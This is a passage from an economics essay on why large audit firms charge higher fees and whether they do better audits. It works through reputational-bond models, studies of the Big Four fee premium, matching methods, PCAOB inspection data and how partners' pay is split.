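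A large firm also faces temptation more often. Suppose 20 of its thousand clients demand silence, each with a 20% chance of exposure. Giving in to one of them pays only if fewer than 0.5% of the other clients would leave after a scandal. If the firm gives in to all 20, at least one exposure is almost certain, but the firm keeps 800 in quasi-rents, so giving in pays if fewer than about 2% would leave. A firm that has already given in to some clients therefore has less reason to refuse the next. Even so, the small firm with one such demand would give in unless more than 56% of its clients would leave, so size is still a large advantage in this example.

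### A large client in a small office

Many people make the decisions in an audit firm with a thousand clients. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, point out that local offices of the Big Five negotiated with clients, ran the audits and signed the reports. Measured by clients' sales, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of its American audit business, whereas the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business. An office that lost a big client could have to lay off staff and pay its partners less.

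Suppose the partners care only about their own office. If one client provides 8% of its quasi-rents, they will resist pressure from that client when d × s exceeds 8 ÷ 92, or about 9%, which is close to the figure for the firm with ten clients. An Australian standard suggested that an office should not depend on one client for more than 15% of its fees, which would correspond to a threshold of about 18%. If a client provides half the quasi-rents, then even if exposure were certain and drove away every other client, the partners would lose only as much as they would by losing that one client.

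A bad audit of a large client is also dangerous for the auditor. Reynolds and Francis cite Wilson and Grimlund's finding that after the SEC judged an audit deficient, the office responsible had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the firm's other offices. The local business community may also know which partners did the work. Lawsuits add to the risk, since a claim for 10% of the value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm.

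To see which pressure was stronger, Reynolds and Francis identified the office that performed each of 6,747 American audits for 1996. The 499 offices had between 1 and 139 listed clients each. Of the 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 had received a going-concern report, a warning that the company might not survive another year. After allowing for financial distress and the company's absolute size, Reynolds and Francis found that an office was more likely to warn about a client that was large relative to the office's other clients. Such clients also reported smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look higher.

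This is evidence against the simple view that offices give in to their biggest clients. Francis, whose professorship bore KPMG's name, sent the draft to the SEC while the agency was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, and told the agency that auditors were tougher on large clients. The going-concern result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company close to bankruptcy may not be paying audit fees for much longer. Its future quasi-rents are therefore small, and the auditor gives up little by offending it. The greater danger is a large client that looks healthy and expects to stay for decades. The accruals test covers a wider range of companies, but smaller accruals are only an indirect sign of a stricter auditor.

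Reynolds and Francis also had to estimate each client's importance from the logarithm of its sales, which tracks audit fees well but shrinks the gap between a dominant client and a merely large one. They couldn't tell whether auditors were strict out of fear of lawsuits or concern for their firm's reputation. Because they studied only the Big Five, they didn't test whether small firms were more lenient, as DeAngelo's argument implies.

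Office size does seem to matter. *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing* links larger local offices to better audits and higher fees in American data from 2000 to 2005, beyond any effect of the firm's national size. DeAngelo's argument would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that larger offices have more expertise. Francis later went further, saying in an inaugural lecture at Maastricht University that he had once underestimated how much individual people and teams matter.

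### When trusted auditors become too common

McLennan and Park asked why less trusted auditors survive. If all auditors charged the same, a sound company with an untrusted auditor would gain by moving to a trusted one, because lenders would stop grouping it with companies that had something to hide. The soundest companies would leave first, lenders would then think worse of those that remained, and the next soundest would follow, until untrusted auditors had no clients. Both kinds of auditor can coexist only if trusted ones charge more, and they can keep charging more only if something stops other auditors from becoming trusted too. DeAngelo's model has no such barrier.

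In McLennan and Park's model, each auditor has one client at a time and the audit costs nothing to perform, so the whole fee is profit. The auditor and the company learn from the audit whether the company is sound, but lenders don't. An unsound company can offer a bribe for a favourable report. An auditor who accepts is exposed only if the company later fails and is investigated, and then has to leave the industry. Trusted auditors inherited their reputations, and other auditors can't earn a good reputation however honestly they behave.

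Suppose that unsound companies fail half the time and that the interest rate is again 10%. A trusted auditor who charges 12 has future fees worth 120 and a 50% chance of losing them, so she would want a bribe of at least 60. Suppose also that an unsound company, if it survives, will have 60 left after repaying its loan. After paying the audit fee of 12, it can offer at most 48, so she refuses. If the fee were 9, she would accept a bribe of 45, and the company could offer up to 51. Trusted auditors therefore stay honest only if they can charge at least 10.

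The fee trusted auditors can charge depends on how much of the market they serve. Companies know roughly how likely they are to turn out sound, and the most confident will pay the most for an audit that lenders believe. To expand, trusted auditors have to attract less confident companies, which will pay less, and this pushes the fee down for everyone. Expansion also makes companies without a trusted audit look worse to lenders, which makes a trusted audit more valuable. McLennan and Park find that the first effect is stronger except in unusual cases. If trusted auditors expand far enough, the fee drops below the level that keeps them honest.

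The models reach different conclusions mainly because the client influences the auditor differently in each. DeAngelo's client can threaten to take away its own business, so when quasi-rents fall, the auditor's temptation to give in falls along with the bond. McLennan and Park's client can pay a bribe out of whatever it stands to gain from a false report, and that sum does not shrink when audit fees do. But their model omits the protection that comes from having many clients. A firm with a thousand clients might refuse a bribe of 51 even at a fee of 9, because exposure could cost it far more than one client's fees.

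McLennan and Park also considered reforms such as banning auditors from selling consulting services to their audit clients, but regarded them as a stopgap. These reforms would make each client less important to its auditor, so trusted auditors could expand further before becoming dishonest. In one sample of large American companies, the Big Eight's share of audits rose from 51.8% in 1965 to 66.6% in 1980, and a broader study put the largest firms' share well above 80% from 1988 to 1999. Nobody knows what share would be too much. Most of the fee studies that McLennan and Park reviewed still found the largest firms charging more than smaller rivals, so their premium had apparently survived at least part of this growth.

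## Why the largest audit firms charge more

A company that could hire a small audit firm for 100 may pay a Big Four firm 130 instead. Only the part of the extra 30 that exceeds the large firm's extra costs is evidence of a bond.

### What the extra fee might pay for

Large firms may do better work with more expensive staff. If so, the accounts they audit would be more reliable, but their profits would be only ordinary. *Further Evidence on Auditor Selection Bias and The Big 4 Premium* (Clatworthy, Makepeace and Peel, 2007) cites research by Blokdijk and colleagues, who found that the Big Five put about as much total effort into audits as smaller firms but did better audits because they divided the effort differently. A fee that only covers the cost of better work adds nothing to the bond except the return on investments the firm could not resell, such as its own training programmes.

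Clients may instead be paying for the auditor's name. If lenders trust accounts more when a Big Four firm has signed them, the company pays less interest and can share the saving with its auditor. Clatworthy and colleagues mention evidence that newly public companies borrow more cheaply if they have a large auditor. If this explanation is right, the premium should be highest for companies that most need outsiders' trust, and it should fall if the auditor's reputation suffers. This premium is the one in Klein and Leffler's model, and the auditor would lose it after a scandal.

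A third possibility is that the premium pays for insurance. Investors who lose money can sue the auditor, and a large firm has more money to pay them. *Long term trends in Auditor Choice* traces this idea to Dye's theory of auditor wealth. If it is right, the premium should be larger where investors sue more often. An auditor that charges 10 a year to cover claims averaging 10 a year makes no profit from that charge, so this part of the premium is not a bond.

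Big Four firms may also charge more because they have market power over companies with no real alternative. If so, their profits should be high, and the largest companies should pay the highest premiums. These profits are quasi-rents, but they are part of the reputational bond only if clients would leave after an audit failure, which is doubtful when clients have few alternatives.

Finally, Big Four clients may simply be harder to audit, in which case there would be no bond. The premium should then shrink as researchers compare companies that are more alike, and a client that moved to a smaller firm would save little.

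### How researchers estimate the premium

The usual method is a regression of the form

ln(fee) = a + b × BigFour + c₁ × ln(assets) + c₂ × ln(sales) + … + e,

where BigFour is 1 if the company has a Big Four auditor and 0 if it does not. The dots stand for measures of complexity, such as the number of subsidiaries, and of risk, such as debt. Because the fee is in logarithms, b gives a proportional difference. If b is 0.27, a Big Four client pays e^0.27, or 1.31, times as much as a similar client of a smaller firm, which is a premium of 31%.

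The residual, e, is the part of the fee that the other terms do not explain. If the formula predicts a fee of 100 and the company pays 120, the residual is ln(1.2), or about 0.18. The extra 20 could reflect untidy records, a risk that the accounts don't show, profit for the auditor, weak bargaining by the client or chance. It does not include the average Big Four premium, which b measures, unless the researcher leaves out the BigFour term.

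According to Clatworthy and colleagues, Moizer's 1997 survey of international research put the largest firms' fee premium between 16% and 37%. *Audit Fees* (Hay, Knechel and Wong, 2006) combined 147 published studies and found strong support for the view that the largest firms charge more. *Meta-regression in auditing research* (Hay and Knechel, 2017) concluded that the literature somewhat overstates the premium, because studies that find one are more likely to be published.

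The size of the premium also depends on which firms are compared. *The impact of auditor brand name on auditor remuneration* (Ratzinger-Sakel and Schönberger, 2018) estimated it at 8.7% among large private companies in Germany. For listed American companies from 2006 to 2014, the estimates in *Do clients get what they pay for?* imply that the Big Four charged about 22% more on average than Grant Thornton, one of the next largest firms, and more than twice as much as auditors with only a few listed clients.

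### The dispute over client selection

Researchers cannot observe everything that makes an audit expensive. If companies with weak internal controls need more checking and also tend to hire Big Four firms, a regression of audit fees that leaves out internal controls would show a Big Four premium even if every auditor charged the same for the same work.

A two-stage correction developed by the economist James Heckman tries to allow for such hidden differences. The first stage predicts each company's chance of hiring a Big Four firm from its size, debt and other visible traits. A company with a predicted chance of 5% that hires one anyway probably has a hidden reason. The second stage adds a measure of this surprise to the fee regression. For a Big Four client the measure is

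λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z),

where z is the company's score from the first stage, Φ(z) is its predicted chance of hiring a Big Four firm, and φ is the height of the normal bell curve at z. It is about 2.1 for a company with a 5% chance and 0.1 for one with a 95% chance. If surprising Big Four clients pay unusually high fees, the correction attributes part of the premium to their hidden traits.

In 2004 Chaney, Jeter and Shivakumar applied this method to private companies in the UK. An ordinary regression showed a premium, but it disappeared after the correction for selection. They concluded that clients of the Big Five would have paid more at a smaller firm, and later reported similar results for listed American companies. On this view, each company hires the kind of auditor that can audit it most cheaply, and higher average fees are not evidence of a valuable reputation. However, other researchers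 found that correcting for selection made the premium larger.

Clatworthy and colleagues at Cardiff Business School used several methods to estimate the premium that Big Four auditors charge. Their sample was 36,674 private British companies, of which 3,038 had a Big Four auditor.

| Method | Estimated premium |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 31% |
| Decomposition | 29% |
| Matching on the predicted chance of hiring a Big Four firm | 29–36% |
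| Matching on size, profitability and complexity, then regression | 27–36% |
| Selection correction, both stages estimated together | 85% |
| Selection correction, usual two-stage version | 223% |

Most of the raw gap in fees reflects the Big Four's larger and more complex clients. A typical Big Four client paid £12,537, about 4.6 times as much as a typical client of a smaller firm. Clatworthy and colleagues estimated separate pricing formulas for the two groups, then used the smaller firms' formula to price the Big Four's clients. This gave a typical fee of £9,710, and the Big Four's actual fee was still 29% higher.

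For the first kind of matching, they paired each Big Four client with a company that had almost the same predicted chance of hiring a Big Four firm but had hired a smaller one. For the second, they paired companies directly on their visible traits, ran a regression on the pairs, and repeated this 2,000 times with different random pairings. The premium was positive and statistically significant every time.

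The selection corrections gave much less stable results, mainly because the measure of surprise comes from nearly the same facts used in the fee regression. Among Big Four clients, the other variables accounted for 98.6% of its variation, which left little to distinguish a hidden trait from an effect of size. The method works better with a variable that affects the choice of auditor but not the fee. Clatworthy and colleagues tried several, and only the change in a company's assets over the year passed their tests. With this variable, the usual two-stage version implied that a Big Four firm would charge 21% less than a smaller firm if hidden differences had no effect, compared with 69% less without the variable.

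The samples also differed. The Big Five audited half of the companies in Chaney and colleagues' data, whose average assets were £24m, while the Big Four audited 8% of the companies in the Cardiff sample, whose average assets were £6m. The earlier fee model also left out sales, and the Cardiff results changed when Clatworthy and colleagues left sales out of theirs.

Matching avoids these problems by assuming that hidden differences don't matter once the visible ones are equal. If two companies look the same on paper but the Big Four client has worse records, matching still counts its extra fee as a premium. The Cardiff study therefore does not prove that the auditor causes the whole 30%, but it does show that visible differences between clients cannot explain the premium away, and that Chaney and colleagues' result was too fragile to overturn the earlier research.

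### Telling costs from profits

Doogar and colleagues attributed unusually high fees mostly to costs, because such fees persisted about as strongly when clients moved from one Big Four firm to another as when they stayed. This finding has limited bearing on the Big Four premium because it concerns the residual, the part of a fee that a formula doesn't predict. If all four firms add 10 to every fee as a return on their names, a formula estimated from Big Four clients will include the 10 in its prediction, so it won't appear in the residual. A client moving from one Big Four firm to another will also keep paying the 10.

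*Do clients get what they pay for?* splits the unexplained part of the fee in two. Its regression uses 29,440 annual observations of American companies and has a separate term for each of 378 auditors instead of a single Big Four term. One part is the auditor's premium, the amount by which its fees exceed other auditors' fees for similar clients. The other is specific to the engagement, which is one client's audit in one year. If the formula predicts a fee of 100 for each of two clients and auditor A charges them 120 and 140, A's premium is roughly 30%, and the 10 by which each fee differs from 130 is specific to that engagement.

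The researchers looked at 1,444 cases in which a company changed auditors, to check whether the auditor's premium merely reflected its clients. When the new auditor's usual premium was 10% higher than the old one's, the company's fee rose by about 5% more than its other characteristics would predict. This is better evidence than a comparison of different companies, because a company's fixed hidden traits can't explain a change in its own fee. It suggests that the auditor accounts for much, but not all, of the difference in price.

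Clients of more expensive auditors also had fewer serious restatements. About 3.4% of the annual accounts later needed one, but an auditor premium roughly 38% higher was associated with a rate between 2.5% and 2.9%. High engagement-specific fees were not associated with fewer restatements, and in one test they were associated with more, as expected if these fees partly reflect risky clients. Companies with expensive auditors were also more likely to restate their unaudited quarterly figures. If these companies had worse accounts to begin with, the comparison of annual accounts may understate how much their auditors helped.

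These results count against the idea that the premium reflects only harder clients or market power. They cannot separate the cost of better work from a return on reputation, because a firm that spends the whole premium on better staff would produce the same pattern. The link with restatements weakened over time, although the price differences remained. There was no clear link among the Big Four, whose prices were similar. In later years clients became more likely to dismiss expensive auditors, so some clients may have decided that the extra assurance was no longer worth the price.

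Profits are more direct evidence. Large British audit firms publish their accounts, unlike American ones, and *Audit-Firm Profitability* (Chen, Elemes and colleagues, 2022) used the accounts of 58 firms from 2008 to 2020. The Big Four had higher profit margins than the others, which suggests that their extra fees exceed their extra costs. Their profits were higher with large and listed clients, while smaller firms made more from small private ones.

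A profit margin still overstates the quasi-rent, because a partnership's profit includes the partners' pay for their work. If a partner receives £800,000 and could earn £600,000 elsewhere, only £200,000 is quasi-rent.

Chen and colleagues also found that clients of more profitable audit firms manipulated their earnings less and had fewer restatements. They suggest that profitable firms can afford better staff and technology, and that partners who share in the whole firm's profits have more to lose by giving in to one client. The second reason is essentially DeAngelo's bond, while better staff and technology would improve audits even if nobody punished bad ones. It is hard to tell which reason matters more. Good audits might also raise profits, although the results held after Chen and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between firms and used methods meant to rule out reverse causation.

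### Lawsuits and lack of choice

The German premium of 8.7% helps test the insurance explanation, because auditors in Germany face little risk of lawsuits. Ratzinger-Sakel and Schönberger also chose companies that smaller firms could realistically audit, which reduces the role of market power. PwC and KPMG, which led the market for listed companies, charged significantly more than smaller firms. EY did not, even though it had the most clients in the sample. If clients were paying for insurance or better training, EY should have earned a premium too. The result fits better with clients paying for a well-known name, though an estimate for one firm is less precise than one for all four.

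Insurance may still be valuable in America, where the risk of lawsuits is higher. Researchers could measure its value by studying a large auditor's sudden bankruptcy. The auditor's completed audits would be no worse than before, but investors could no longer expect much compensation for errors in them. A fall in its clients' share prices would suggest that investors had valued the insurance, unless they were only worried about the cost and delay of finding a new auditor.

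Market power is most plausible as an explanation for higher fees when the clients are the largest companies. Walton College's *Is It Worth It?* reports that the Big Four audited all 457 Fortune 500 companies for which public information was available. Clatworthy and colleagues cite a 2006 report by the consultancy Oxera, which found that some large British companies had no effective choice of auditor. Market power is a weaker explanation for the Cardiff premium of about 30%, since the Big Four did only 8% of the audits studied.

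*Long term trends in Auditor Choice* studies American companies that left the Big Four. Clients with the largest fee increases were less likely than others to move to a smaller firm, which the paper explains by a growing demand for Big Four audits among the clients that stayed. This pattern was clearest among medium-sized companies, for which smaller auditors competed actively, so the main explanation is probably not that auditors raised fees most for clients that could not easily leave.

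### The part a failure could destroy

Suppose that, of the extra 30 in the opening example, 16 pays for more expensive work, 4 covers expected claims and 10 is profit. These amounts are invented because none of the studies above divides the premium this way. If the client leaves, the firm no longer has the 20 in costs for work and claims, so it loses only the 10 in profit each year. At 10% interest, that lost profit is worth 100, which is the bond. Treating the whole premium as profit would give a bond of 300.

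A client that stays after a scandal may still refuse to pay extra for the firm's name. If 6 of the annual premium of 10 comes from reputation and 4 from a lack of alternatives, the firm loses 6 a year on this client, a loss with a present value of 60. The firm can lose the return on its reputation even if the client stays, but it risks losing the profit from market power only if the client can leave.

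The bond could also be larger than the premium, because both large and small firms may earn client-specific quasi-rents, which would not appear in the difference between their fees.

A scandal can also raise the profits of the firms that survive it. Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five, collapsed in 2002 after large audit failures. *Long term trends in Auditor Choice* explains that the collapse could have lowered the premium by creating distrust of large auditors or raised it by removing a competitor. The premium grew between 2000 and 2004, but the cause is uncertain because a new law also required more intensive audits. Andersen lost even its market-power profits because its clients could move to the other four firms. If a failure discredited all four at once, they might lose much less, because their largest clients would still need one of them.

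## Whether the largest audit firms do better audits

Companies that pay extra for a Big Four audit may be getting better work, a better-known name, or both. Researchers cannot judge the audits directly to find out which, because the working papers are confidential. They rely instead on proxies, which are visible outcomes that should be more or less common when audits are good.

### Signs of a good audit

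One common proxy for audit quality is the size of a company's discretionary accruals. Accruals are the gap between a company's profit and the cash it took in. Suppose a company with assets of 1,000 reports a profit of 100 but took in only 70, so its accruals are 30. Researchers predict its accruals from its sales growth, its property and equipment, and the figures of other companies in its industry. If they predict 22, the remaining 8, or 0.8% of assets, are discretionary accruals. Managers may have used them to make the accounts look better, and a strict auditor should allow fewer of them. But they may also be honest accounting for an unusual year.

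The other proxies have gaps of their own.

| Proxy | Expected result of better audits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Fewer corrections to published accounts | Errors that nobody finds |
| Going-concern opinions | More warnings about companies close to failure | Audits of healthy companies; extra warnings may be excess caution |
| Cost of capital | Investors accept a lower return | Whether their trust is justified |
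| Analysts' accuracy | Closer forecasts of profit | Other reasons why some companies are easy to forecast |
| Inspection findings | Fewer audits with too little evidence | Whether the accounts were wrong |

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, argue for using restatements to measure audit quality because an audit exists to catch serious errors. They answer the objection that an auditor who does nothing will usually be right by saying that such an auditor would miss an error when one came along. This is a fair answer for a whole market observed over many years, but it doesn't help much in judging a small firm. At the earlier example's 1% chance of exposure per audit, a firm that checks nothing and has ten clients will be exposed about once a decade.

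### Comparing companies that could have hired either kind of auditor

Most large companies hire the Big Four, and large companies' accounts tend to look better on these proxies anyway. *Matching*, a textbook chapter, reports that in 2019 the Big Four audited 16% of companies with a market value between $1m and $10m, but 97% of those worth between $10bn and $100bn.

Suppose auditors have no effect on discretionary accruals, which average 5% of assets at large companies and 11% at small ones. Big Four firms audit 90 of 100 large companies and 20 of 100 small ones. Their 110 clients then average 6.1% and the other 90 companies average 10.3%, so the Big Four look much stricter only because most of their clients are large.

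Propensity-score matching, which Clatworthy and colleagues used for fees, pairs companies by their predicted chance of hiring a Big Four firm. It matches each of the ten large companies that chose a smaller auditor with one of the 90 large ones that chose a Big Four firm, and each of the 20 small companies that chose a Big Four firm with one of the 80 small ones that did not. Across these 30 pairs, both groups average 9%, and the false difference disappears. But 140 of the 200 companies drop out of the comparison.

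With real companies the pairs are never exact. *Matching* shows the problem with 5,000 invented companies whose auditors had no effect on quality. An ordinary regression that controlled for company size still showed a large Big Four effect, because quality rose with size along a curve and the regression assumed a straight line. Pairing the companies removed 90% of this false effect, but the rest was still statistically significant. One pair put a company worth $3.5m with one worth $12m.

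As with fees, matching does not control for hidden differences between clients. In *Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality?*, Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2020) say that earlier research left out an important one, the quality of the accounts before the audit.

### A difference that lost its significance

In 2011 Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang matched American companies audited by the Big Four with similar companies audited by other firms, and compared their discretionary accruals, cost of capital and analysts' accuracy. In ordinary regressions, Big Four clients did better on all three measures. After matching, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the usual findings largely reflected differences between the clients, especially in size, but cautioned that they had not settled the question.

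Many later researchers treated it as settled. In *The “Big N” Audit Quality Kerfuffle*, Cready (2020) objects that an effect that loses statistical significance is not necessarily zero. He worked out which effects were compatible with the published figures.

| Advantage of Big Four clients | All companies | Matched companies | 95% interval after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower discretionary accruals, % of assets | 1.79 | 0.18 | −0.30 to 0.66 |
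| Lower cost of capital, percentage points | 0.37 | 0.21 | −0.20 to 0.62 |
| More accurate forecasts (accuracy score) | 0.0042 | 0.0031 | −0.0009 to 0.0070 |

A saving of 0.21 points would be worth $2.1m a year to a company with a market value of $1bn. The interval runs from a loss of $2m to a gain of $6.2m, so the matched comparison is consistent with an auditor being useless or very valuable. This is partly because the matched samples were a ninth to a third the size of the full ones. Cready calculated that if the true effects were as large as the smaller of the estimates from ordinary regressions, the matched tests would detect them 12% of the time for accruals, 30% for cost of capital and 55% for forecasts.

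He slightly overstates his case in saying that the evidence mostly confirms the older findings. The intervals also include effects in favour of smaller auditors, and the accruals estimate fell from 1.79% to 0.18%, far more than chance would explain. But an earlier regression by Butler, Leone and Willenborg, without any matching, had found an accruals effect of only 0.20%, so the larger starting figure may partly reflect how Lawrence and his co-authors measured accruals.

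### Thousands of ways to match

A researcher who uses matching has to choose which traits go into the score, how close the scores in a pair must be, and whether one company can appear in several pairs. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, suspected that the 2011 result depended on these choices. They had a computer make the choices at random, kept the combinations that produced two similar groups of companies, and counted how often a Big Four effect appeared.

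They dropped cost of capital and analysts' accuracy as poor measures of audit quality, and added restatements, going-concern opinions and a separate test of accruals that raise profits. Their main data for 2004 to 2013 contained 18,683 annual observations of Big Four clients and 7,022 of other companies. The table gives results from a run of 5,000 random designs of each type. "Significant" means that the result favoured the Big Four and was significant at the 5% level.

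| Measure | Average effect, each company used once | Designs significant | Average effect, smaller firms' clients reused | Designs significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals, % of assets | −0.7 | 99.7% | −0.7 | 86% |
| Profit-raising accruals, % of assets | −0.7 | 99.7% | −0.7 | 87% |
| Restatements, percentage points | −0.6 | 52% | −0.4 | 16% |
| Going-concern opinions, percentage points | +2.3 | 99.8% | +1.8 | 91% |

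These percentages show how much the result depends on the researcher's choices. Every design draws on the same companies, so the results are not 5,000 separate pieces of evidence, and a hidden difference between clients would distort all of them. Restatements, which come closest to showing that an audit failed, gave the weakest support. They are rare, so even a real effect is hard to detect. Before matching, 1.4% of Big Four clients' accounts needed restating, compared with 2.2% of other companies' accounts.

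DeFond and colleagues also repeated the accruals test on the older period that Lawrence and his co-authors studied. The Big Four effect was 0.3% to 0.5% of assets and was significant in most designs. For cost of capital, however, at most about 1% of designs gave a significant result, so the 2011 finding held for that measure. Low statistical power is again a possible reason for the lack of significant results.

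In a published comment on the 2017 study, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang stood by their view. According to Cready, they pointed out that matching had still cut the accruals effect by 61% to 83%. *Matching* includes an approximate replication in which the effect falls from about 1.5% of assets to between 0.6% and 0.7% but stays significant. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Client size accounts for more than half of the accruals difference found in ordinary regressions, and a smaller difference usually remains.

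Most of the remaining difference is between the Big Four and small firms. When DeFond and colleagues compared the Big Four only with the next largest firms, the effect on accruals was at most 0.3% of assets and was statistically significant in no more than 14% of designs. Compared with small firms, the effect was about 1.3% of assets and almost always significant. The contrast was less sharp for going-concern opinions. The Big Four issued these warnings about 1.5 percentage points more often than the next largest firms and 2 to 3.5 points more often than small firms.

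### When the auditor changes and the client does not

A stronger test would examine companies that changed auditors without choosing to. *Big N Auditors and Audit Quality* (2019) studies 331 companies that moved to one of the largest firms because that firm had acquired their previous auditor. It compares the change in their audit quality with the change at similar companies over the same period. If a proxy for audit quality improves by 3 at the acquired clients and by 1 at the other companies, the estimated effect of the move is 2. Unobserved differences between the companies don't affect this estimate if they stay constant over time.

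Audit quality improved after large firms acquired smaller ones. Mergers among smaller firms had little effect, which counts against the idea that any merger helps by making the auditor bigger. Client selection could still explain some of the improvement, since large firms choose which firms to buy and can turn away clients they dislike, but it explains this result less easily than it explains any of the matching results.

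*How Big-4 Firms Improve Audit Quality* also holds the individual auditor constant. When a partner at a smaller firm joins a Big Four firm, some clients follow, so the same person audits the same company before and after the move. The study, which covers private companies, finds a Big Four effect and traces it to three sources: the Big Four recruited partners who were already better than their colleagues, the partners learned more after they arrived, and they faced stronger incentives or closer monitoring.

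### What inspectors find

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals, inspects the auditors of American listed companies. *Essays on the Value of Audit Quality and Auditor Transparency for Clients* (Erinc, 2021) describes the procedure. Inspectors visit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years. They choose risky audits and may examine only parts of them. The PCAOB publishes the cases in which an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

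Audit quality looks much worse in inspection results than in restatements. Inspectors found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they examined for 2022, and in 2024 the PCAOB's chair called a rate of 46% "unacceptably high". But Doxey and colleagues find that serious misstatements affected about 8.5% of audited accounts in 2005, fewer than 5% by 2007 and only 1% to 2% in recent years. Between August 2004 and July 2021, the PCAOB found 4,412 deficient audits, but these led to only 233 restatements, or about 5%.

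Doxey and colleagues, one of whom holds a professorship named after Ernst & Young, infer that audit quality is very high and that even most deficient audits reached the right opinion. They may be right, but even a careless auditor usually reaches the right opinion. Inspectors also review the auditor's evidence rather than redo the client's accounts, so they could miss errors that a full second audit would catch.

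Estimates of how much misreporting and fraud goes undetected vary greatly. Arthur Andersen's collapse forced its clients to find new auditors, who had strong reason to scrutinize the old accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used what came to light to estimate that 41% of companies had been misstating their accounts and 10% had been committing securities fraud. Doxey and colleagues doubt that these estimates hold for later years.

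They also describe a survey by Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg, in which no executive admitted to financial statement fraud when asked directly. The researchers then hid the question in a list of harmless statements, so that nobody's answer was visible. The estimated share of executives with fraud at their company in the previous five years rose to 12.4%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 23.6%. If the higher estimates are roughly right, the detection probability *d* is low, and a low restatement rate is weak evidence of good audits.

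### Reputation and the other possible causes

DeAngelo predicted that auditors with many clients would do better work because they had more to lose. The contrast between the next largest firms and small ones fits her reasoning quite well. In the earlier example, where the chance of detection times the share of clients who would leave was 2%, an auditor with ten clients gave in to pressure. An auditor with a hundred clients would refuse, because 2% is above its threshold of about 1%, and thousands more clients would not change its decision. This would produce the pattern DeFond and colleagues found, with a large gap at the bottom of the market and a small one at the top.

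Differences in skill would produce the same pattern. A firm with hundreds of clients can train specialists and build tools that a firm with ten cannot afford, and beyond a certain size, further growth may add little. Fear of lawsuits could also explain the pattern.

Regulation is harder to rule out than either, because the PCAOB inspects the Big Four and other firms with many listed clients every year, but small firms only every three years. *Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's operation* finds that annual inspections improved audits more than triennial ones. Using American data from 1999 to 2012, it also finds no significant difference in discretionary accruals between Big Four clients and others once inspections had begun. Cready's objection applies to this result too, and DeFond and colleagues did find a difference after 2004. Still, annual inspections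 may explain some of the audit quality that seems to come from firms protecting their reputations.

The study of partners who changed firms comes closest to separating these causes. Recruitment and learning are matters of skill. A firm protecting a valuable name would be expected to give its partners stronger incentives and monitor them more closely, but a firm worried about lawsuits or inspectors would also monitor them closely. None of these studies measures the quasi-rents that a failure would destroy, so none shows that auditors do better work because they have more to lose.

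Reputation also works as a bond only if clients leave auditors who do poor work, and the evidence on this is mixed. Erinc cites one study that found audit firms' market shares did not change after critical inspection reports and two that found they fell. In a second essay in the same thesis, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio find that clients generally preferred auditors with better inspection results.

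Erinc's study of 1,178 class actions over alleged misreporting found that the accused companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when inspectors had criticised its work in the area of the alleged misconduct. They were less likely to dismiss an auditor with many deficiencies in other areas. Many of the companies that left went to auditors outside the Big Four, which the PCAOB monitors less closely. These companies were apparently avoiding auditors that might now look more carefully, so an auditor could lose clients for improving as well as for doing poor work.

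Doxey and colleagues asked 17 members of company audit committees, the directors who hire auditors, to choose between hypothetical audit teams. When two teams differed only in their record of correct opinions and one other quality, the directors chose the more accurate team in 28 of 34 cases. But 12 of the 17 preferred a team that had been right on only six of its last ten audits to one that had been right on all ten when the less accurate team was better in every other respect, such as communication and experience. The sample is tiny and the choices were hypothetical. Real directors would rarely have such a clear record of accuracy, which presumably makes it even easier for an agreeable auditor to keep its clients.

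### Ordinary errors and rare disasters

All these comparisons depend on events common enough to count. Suppose a careless firm misses one catastrophic fraud in every 10,000 audits and a careful firm misses one in every 20,000. The matched samples that DeFond and colleagues used typically contained about 4,500 Big Four audits when each company appeared once. With 4,500 audits on each side, the expected number of catastrophes would be less than one in each group, so the comparison would not show which firm was better.

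The restatement figures have a similar limitation, because an average over thousands of audits is a poor guide to the few on which most of the harm depends. Doxey and colleagues estimate that restatements wiped out about 0.025% of the American stock market's value in an average year, an effect they call economically trivial. Their data begin in 2005, after the scandals that brought down Andersen. Even in this calmer period, General Electric and Kraft largely account for the two worst spikes.

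A good average does not protect against the few audits that fail badly. In data from before 2002, the largest firms include Arthur Andersen, so whatever advantage the group had on ordinary accounts did not prevent the failures that destroyed Andersen.

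## The reputation of the partner and the reputation of the firm

An audit firm owns the name that clients pay for, but an individual partner decides whether to sign each client's accounts. If his pay depends heavily on one client, his decision could cost the firm far more than he gains from it.

### When giving in pays the partner

The firm in the earlier example has a thousand clients, each worth 40 in future quasi-rents. Suppose that each of its 100 partners looks after ten of them, and that one client demands silence about a false entry. As before, there is a 10% chance of exposure, and a fifth of the other clients would then leave. The firm would therefore rather lose this client's 40 than an expected 800.

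Suppose first that the partner's income comes only from his own ten clients. Refusing costs him 40, while giving in costs him about 7 on average, because most of the clients who might leave belong to his colleagues. He therefore gives in. If the partners pool enough of their profits, he refuses.

| How the firm divides the surplus from each client | Partner's cost of refusing | Partner's expected cost of giving in |
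|---|---|---|
| All to the partner in charge | 40 | 7 |
| Half to him, half shared equally | 20 | 8 |
| A tenth to him, the rest shared equally | 4 | 8 |
| All shared equally | 0.4 | 8 |

The partner refuses if his special share is below about 19%. But equal sharing weakens his reason to work hard. If he gives up leisure worth 1 to do an extra day of checking that saves the firm 40, he gets back only 0.4. Equal sharing also leaves him with only 8 to lose, which a client could outbid with a private favour, such as the promise of a job.

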